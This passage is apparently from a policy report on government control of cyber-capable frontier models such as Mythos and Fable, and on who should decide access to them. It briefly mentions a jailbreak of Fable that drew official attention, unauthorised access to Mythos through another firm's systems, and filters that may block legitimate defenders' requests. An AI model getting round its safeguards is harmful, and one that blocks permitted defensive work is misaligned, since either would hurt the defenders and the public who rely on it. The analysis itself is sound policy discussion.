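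Telling a government first is reasonable here. Software makers can repair one faulty program in days, but replacing a common form of encryption means changing a vast number of systems, and a published method would help attackers in the meantime. The method may not stay secret, though, because two rivals found weaknesses independently, and a third company could do the same and publish.

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' statement did not announce a pause, but it said they had restricted access to the findings. If the report is right, the government had gone from asking who may use a finished model to asking what a company may study with one. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because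 nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

### The charge that Anthropic invited control

Sacks blames Anthropic for the government's interest. In his account, the company's alarm about its own product led officials to demand a say over every company's products. He said on a podcast in June that Dario Amodei came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks said this worried everyone, although he conceded that there was "some truth to it".

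Trump signed the order eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Anthropic says it worked closely with the government from about late April as officials developed the order's approach. Days before Lutnick's June letter, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block the release of a model that outside assessment had found to present unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, which the letter did not provide.

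Sacks is not a neutral witness, since he reportedly helped to stop the broader May order and then defended the action against Fable. His account also explains the June order better than it explains the letter ten days later. Amazon's report and the quarrel over Anthropic's response prompted the letter. Still, officials might have paid less attention to a minor jailbreak if they had never heard of Mythos.

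### Why a state might want control anyway

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, had predicted much of this in May. He argues in *Cut Off* that security agencies have their own reasons to turn one company's restriction into a general rule. They may doubt that developers can keep dangerous abilities away from criminals and foreign states. They may also want to learn which software flaws a new model will expose so they can use them before anyone fixes them. An agency with that second motive would want early access even to a model its developer called harmless.

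Leicht thinks the same pressures will cut off allied countries. Serving another customer takes scarce computing power, unlike selling another copy of ordinary software, so a developer short of chips has less reason to fight for foreign buyers. Fear of distillation and of theft from poorly guarded foreign data centres also encourages limits. Once Washington controls access, it can use that control in unrelated disputes, for example by withholding models during trade talks. Leicht regards the outcome as bad for innovation but does not blame Anthropic for any of this.

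The events of June gave the argument some support. The licence requirement made no exception for allies, and the organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June were American. Only weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that it would extend Glasswing to more than 15 countries. But Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, and American customers had been without it for as long as foreign ones. Eighteen days of disruption are much weaker evidence than a lasting cut-off would be.

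Leicht proposes that allies offer American companies cheap power for data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to the best models. If the access stopped, allies would cut off the power, so the companies would have reason to lobby Washington against restrictions. But in the June case Anthropic complied within hours, so the lobbying would probably begin after an ally had already lost the model.

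Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* argues that drastic action is inevitable, because if Mythos was not powerful enough to justify it, "the next one will be, or the one after that". OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on AISI's tests by the end of April, so Anthropic could not have hidden the capability for long by staying silent.

### What could settle the dispute

These accounts can both be right because they partly answer different questions. Sacks explains why government control came in the summer of 2026, while Leicht and Stratechery explain why it would come at some point. Anthropic's warning may have brought forward control that another model would have caused a few months later.

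Dated government records would test Sacks's claim most directly. If agencies were already drafting a vetting scheme or testing models for one before Amodei's visit in April, the warning mattered less than he says. If the first drafts followed the visit and cited it, he has a good case.

The government let OpenAI sell GPT-5.5 without any comparable public restriction, which counts against the idea that capability alone leads to government control. It then held back GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI had not called that model too dangerous to release, so a company can lose control of a launch without having warned about the model. The June order and the Fable letter already existed by then, however, so this case cannot show that the government would have taken control without Anthropic.

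The Chinese government evidently did not stop Moonshot AI from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. So a state can tolerate the open publication of a model this capable, at least when foreign rivals already have better ones.

Another possible explanation is that the administration simply disliked Anthropic. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export control. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models. Hostility would explain why Anthropic received an order with no warning period while OpenAI received a request, but so would a refusal by Anthropic to cooperate, which Sacks alleged.

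The four members of Congress asked for the evidence that would decide between those two readings: when officials first raised the problem with Anthropic, whether they gave it a chance to fix the fault, and whether they tested every developer's models against the same standard. If other models had the same weakness and officials took no action against them, capability could not explain why they targeted Anthropic. If the records show that officials made a clear request and Anthropic refused, the charge of a vendetta becomes much weaker.

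## Whether a private company should decide who gets access

The June dispute over Claude Fable 5 was about when a government may overrule a developer. Other critics doubt that the developer should have made the decision at all. They question its legitimacy, meaning its right to decide rather than how well it decided. Anthropic could have admitted the same organisations a fair public process would have chosen and still have had no right to choose them. Counts of flaws found and patched show how much depends on who decides, but they cannot establish who has the right to.

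### The objection step by step

The argument has four premises:

1. Access to the strongest models gives an organisation large advantages over those without it.
2. A private company chooses who gets access.
3. The people whom the choice affects have no say in it and nobody to appeal to.
4. Nobody has a right to hold such power over people who can neither influence nor contest it.

If all four are true, the company's power is illegitimate even when the company uses it well.

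Claude Mythos Preview clearly gave its users an advantage in April, though the advantage shrank late that month when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved comparable. Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) describes the issue as who gets time to prepare and who has to manage the consequences. People without access also faced a risk. ThePrint's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that unauthorised users reached the model through another company's systems on the day it was announced. Anthropic found no sign that this affected its own systems.

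Anthropic chose which organisations could join Project Glasswing. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of the project, notes that external researchers could use only public models. Most people who might have judged the selection therefore could not test what the chosen organisations had received. Anthropic also declined to name the roughly 150 organisations it added in June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Keeping the names secret makes it harder for attackers to know whose accounts to steal, but it also means that patients cannot find out whether their hospital's software supplier is in the programme.

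The premise about appeals is partly out of date, because applicants can now read detailed requirements and, if Anthropic turns them down, apply again after seven days. Anthropic lists general grounds for refusal, such as being unable to confirm what an organisation does, but it does not promise to explain an individual refusal or let an outsider review it.

In a forum thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes passing the identity check but failing OpenAI's verification. Support staff replied that they could neither override nor explain the result, and that the programme allowed no retries or appeals. The researcher suspected a software fault, because Anthropic had granted approval instantly and a colleague had passed OpenAI's check after trying several devices. One complaint is little evidence of how often this happens,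 but it shows that an automated check can be as hard to contest as a hand-picked list.

People disagree most about the fourth premise. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) defends a demanding version, under which private rules that work like public ones need a credible link to an identifiable political community. On this view, better procedures inside the company cannot supply that link, so its supporters will want a law. On a milder version, a company could hold the power legitimately if it gave reasons and accepted outside review, so a good appeals panel can be enough.

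### Manufacturer, regulator and appeals court

Tanya Verma objects that the developer is manufacturer, regulator and appeals court at once. Other industries usually separate these roles. For example, a drug company makes a medicine, a public agency decides whether the company may sell it, and a court can hear a complaint about the agency. Anthropic builds the model, writes the conditions for using it, and judges both first applications and reapplications, so a bias at one stage is likely to go uncorrected at the others.

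Anthropic's best defence is that someone had to decide who got access before there was a law on it. In April 2026 no public body had the job of allocating access to a model like Mythos Preview, and waiting for legislators to create one would itself have been a decision to keep every defender out in the meantime.

That defence justifies acting for a while, but it does not explain why the same company must hear the complaints. Anthropic could appoint outsiders to do that without waiting for anyone else. The defence also gets weaker each month. In April Anthropic wrote that an independent body "might be the ideal home" for Glasswing's work in the medium term, but in October it moved the partners into its own verification programme instead. Anthropic had in mind a body to host large security projects, not one to hear complaints from rejected applicants, but an independent body could have done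 both.

### Concentrated power

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. But he objects to what he calls a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can work with the best systems only by joining one of a few companies or getting its consent. He considers Anthropic's secret limits on AI research in Fable 5 a bad decision, but sees a deeper fault in the company's assumption that the decision was its own to make.

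Konwinski's main precedent is the internet. Telecommunications and computing companies had strong reasons to keep its infrastructure closed, but Vint Cerf's protocols and Tim Berners-Lee's web let anyone build on it without permission. He also argues that openness improves safety, because independent researchers find mistakes that insiders miss. The precedent supports his claim about innovation better than his claim about safety, since an AI model, unlike a communication protocol, can write a working attack for anyone who uses it. Konwinski partly allows for this by rejecting "openness at all costs".

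The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that restriction uses up money and attention that should go to better patching and sturdier systems. The think tank notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from CISA, the federal cyber defence agency, for 2027. It concedes that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but fears that less well-meaning companies will cite it as a precedent.

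The claim about diverted effort is plausible but unproven. The proposed cut was the government's own budget decision, and Anthropic paired its restriction with credits and donations for repairs. The shortage of people to check and patch flaws is a good reason to spend more on that work, whether or not developers restrict their models.

General release is also a unilateral decision, and both critics have to account for that. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, it would have exposed hospitals and their patients to new attacks without asking them. Publishing the weights would have made that exposure permanent, and Anthropic could not have fully undone even a hosted release.

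This reply justifies withholding the model, but not how Anthropic then chose who got access. General release would at least have treated customers alike. Once Anthropic decided against it, the company had to choose among organisations that all wanted to defend themselves, and its own interests could influence that choice. The first partners included Amazon, which invests in Anthropic. The partners also maintain software that much of the world uses, which is a sufficient reason to pick them, but a rejected applicant cannot check whether they were picked for that reason or for Anthropic's own interests.

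### Countries that depend on one company's list

ThePrint reports that no Indian bank, government agency or technology company was among the first organisations with access to Mythos. Kazim Rizvi, who founded the policy group The Dialogue, called the exclusion "a security and sovereignty concern". India's main instant-payment system handles over 18 billion transactions a month, and Rizvi feared that such a model could combine minor flaws in several connected systems into one serious attack.

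The payment companies Razorpay and Pine Labs were among those that asked Anthropic for access to Mythos to test their systems (Bloomberg, *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos*, 2026). In June Anthropic admitted a small number of undisclosed Indian organisations (Free Press Journal, *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, 2026). The US licence requirement of 12 June then cut India off again (Chowdhury, *Mythos Blocked*, 2026).

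A month later, India was still negotiating with both Anthropic and Washington. Its cyber emergency agency, CERT-In, was using substitute models to search for flaws. These offered around 60 to 70% of Mythos's capabilities, according to *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026), though the figure is only a rough guide because no measure was given. Within three months, India's access had depended first on Anthropic's decision and then on the US government's.

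Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* relays a list of 14 of the countries given access to Claude Mythos in June, all described as friendly to the United States. None of the 14 is in Africa or Latin America. *The agentic year*, an essay on African technology, asks who will protect the continent's infrastructure if American companies control the tools. Alliance membership was not a strict condition, though. India has access, and Outlook Business' *What is Anthropic's Mythos AI and What Does India's Access Mean?* notes that it belongs to neither NATO nor the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

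A country that gets access still depends on the supplier. Pravin Kaushal, an Indian entrepreneur writing in The Wire, warns that a foreign company's filter can determine whether an Indian defender's work is treated as an attack. He points out that Hugging Face used an open model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July.

Anthropic could reply that a seller may choose its customers, that India has no more right to Claude than to any other company's product, and that fear of misuse is a good reason to refuse a sale. This argument works for most goods because buyers can go elsewhere. Where they have no alternative, the law often restricts the seller's choice, for example by requiring electricity companies to serve anyone who accepts the standard terms. Buyers had no alternative to Anthropic for only about three weeks after its announcement, so the case for treating it as a utility was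 already weak by May.

But the next supplier was also American and also vetted people who wanted the fullest cyber capabilities. A handful of companies with similar lists can all refuse the same applicant. The model also differs from ordinary goods because a country that cannot buy it will still face attacks once criminals obtain something like it.

### A hospital-software firm and a foreign agency

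Two hypothetical cases help separate these arguments. In the first, a firm with 12 employees maintains patient-record software for hospitals that serve 2 million people. Anthropic denies the firm access but grants it to a competitor whose software serves 120 million.

This ranking is sensible when there are few places to give, because the larger firm's repairs protect 60 times as many patients. Anthropic used a similar test when it chose partners in June. But if there are 60 small firms of this size, together they serve as many patients as the large one, and assessing firms one at a time excludes them all. The refusal may also lead some hospitals to switch to the competitor, which can tell them that a frontier model has checked its code.

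Under the rules in force in December, the small firm would probably qualify for Defense Access, Anthropic's lowest tier, but it would have more trouble getting permission to write exploits that prove how serious a flaw is. To get that permission, an in-house team must document its company's security programme, for instance with a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least 12 months. The large competitor probably has these already. The small firm could hire an approved testing company instead, but this would cost it more relative to its size.

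A seller's freedom to choose its customers would excuse the refusal if it affected only the two firms. It is a much weaker defense when patients, who have no contract with Anthropic, would suffer if the small firm missed a flaw.

In the second case, a foreign democracy's cyber agency applies for access. The agency protects hospitals and ministries, but it is part of the country's intelligence service. Anthropic has good reason to hesitate, because the government could order the agency to share its access with spies, and an exploit that exposes a flaw in the agency's own network would also work against a neighbouring country's.

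Even if Anthropic has no right to decide who gets access, it does not follow that the agency has a right to the model. The legitimacy objection seems to favour the agency, because the agency answers to voters and Anthropic does not. But citizens of the countries the agency spies on also have a stake in the refusal, and they have no vote over either the agency or Anthropic.

The closest real case is ENISA, the European Union's cyber agency. Anthropic invited it to join Glasswing, then told it in June that access was no longer possible, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. Other participants kept their access, so Techzine inferred that Anthropic was judging each organisation separately in light of the US restrictions, using undisclosed criteria. Fear of spying would be a weak explanation for excluding ENISA, because it is not an intelligence service.

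### What each remedy would change

Published criteria would help the hospital firm if it were close to qualifying, because it could obtain a missing certificate and apply again, but not if the criterion was size. The foreign agency would learn that its legal duties counted against it, but it could not change its country's laws. Kaushal suggests that governments could demand another kind of disclosure as buyers. Under this proposal, India would buy AI systems only from suppliers that publish how often their filters block legitimate requests.

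Giving refused applicants reasons and a right to appeal would catch simple mistakes, such as a company name that does not match the public register. Having outsiders hear the appeals would also end the arrangement Verma objects to. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, an essay by an adviser to technology companies, cites as a precedent Meta's Oversight Board, which the author helped to design. The board can overrule Meta's decisions about what people may post. A panel on access would have to be quick, since a model's lead over its rivals may last only weeks. The panel could do less for the foreign agency if the real reason for refusal was secret intelligence or an objection from Washington.

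The same essay proposes turning Glasswing into an industry-wide body with its own board and funding. To be credible, it would need independent experts, real consequences for companies that stay out, participation by nearly all frontier developers and an outside authority to back its judgements. The Federal Trade Commission could be that authority under existing law, because a company that publicly joins a code and then breaks it may be deceiving the public. An advertising industry body has taken more than 120 compliance actions under a similar arrangement.

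This body could reserve places for small suppliers as a group, which would solve the problem of the 60 hospital-software firms. The essay also acknowledges that the body could become a cartel, with established companies making competitors ask for permission. The small firm would then be worse off than before, because it could no longer try a second developer. The foreign agency would gain little, since an American body would have had to obey the June licence requirement just as Anthropic did.

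Toh and Jain would have national AI safety institutes or a standards body, rather than the industry, run the access tiers. They rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its declared use and safety record. The system goes into the highest tier that any of these ratings indicates. Mythos Preview would be in the top tier, which is open only to vetted organisations. The scheme is clearer about which models to restrict than about who should have access to them. Its tests for users, such as legitimate need and organisational responsibility, do not settle how to choose between the two hospital suppliers.

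A regulator helps the small firm mainly because it usually has to give reasons, which a court can review. But public control does not guarantee fair treatment. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* called the US government's June action "rushed, opaque, and legally dubious". The foreign agency would be applying to another country's regulator, which does not answer to voters in the agency's own country.

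An international body could represent both countries. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) suggests one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but concedes that current politics favour an arms race. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) makes the more achievable proposal that middle-sized powers share information and negotiate with AI companies as a bloc. The bloc would have some leverage because the companies want these countries as customers and want to avoid a widespread crisis.

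Unlike the other remedies, public funding makes exclusion less harmful. A public team with access to a strong model could scan the small firm's code and help write the patches, so the firm would never need an account. This might protect patients better than access alone, because too few people can check and repair flaws. Konwinski wants a publicly supported research commons with frontier-scale computing. He admits that it could not match the largest companies' budgets. It would also still have to decide who could use it.

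The foreign agency's government could also pay for more capacity at home. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reports that Indian proposals after the June shutdown included a fund of $5 billion a year and wider use of open models. India already rents out more than 38,000 AI chips through a public portal, and Kaushal wants part of its public computing power reserved for defensive security research. An industry expert quoted by ThePrint thinks a national model would not address the problem, because the systems at risk are ordinary banking software and operating systems. On that view, software suppliers should keep attacking and repairing their own products.

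| Remedy | Small hospital-software firm | Foreign cyber agency |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Learns what to fix, unless it is simply too small | Learns the objection but can rarely remove it |
| Reasons and outside appeals | Can correct mistakes, if the panel acts within days | Gains little if the reasons are secret |
| Independent allocation | May get a place reserved for small firms | Remains subject to US law |
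| Tiers run by a regulator | Can usually challenge a refusal in court | Depends on another country's regulator |
| Public funding | Gets help with repairs without needing access | Builds its own defences with weaker models |

A developer could give reasons for its decisions and appoint an outside appeals panel within weeks, without any new law. That would help the hospital firm a great deal and meet the milder standard of legitimacy. None of the remedies gives the foreign agency a right to the model. Its government can negotiate for access or invest in reducing its need for the model, but Anthropic or the US government can end any agreement at any time.
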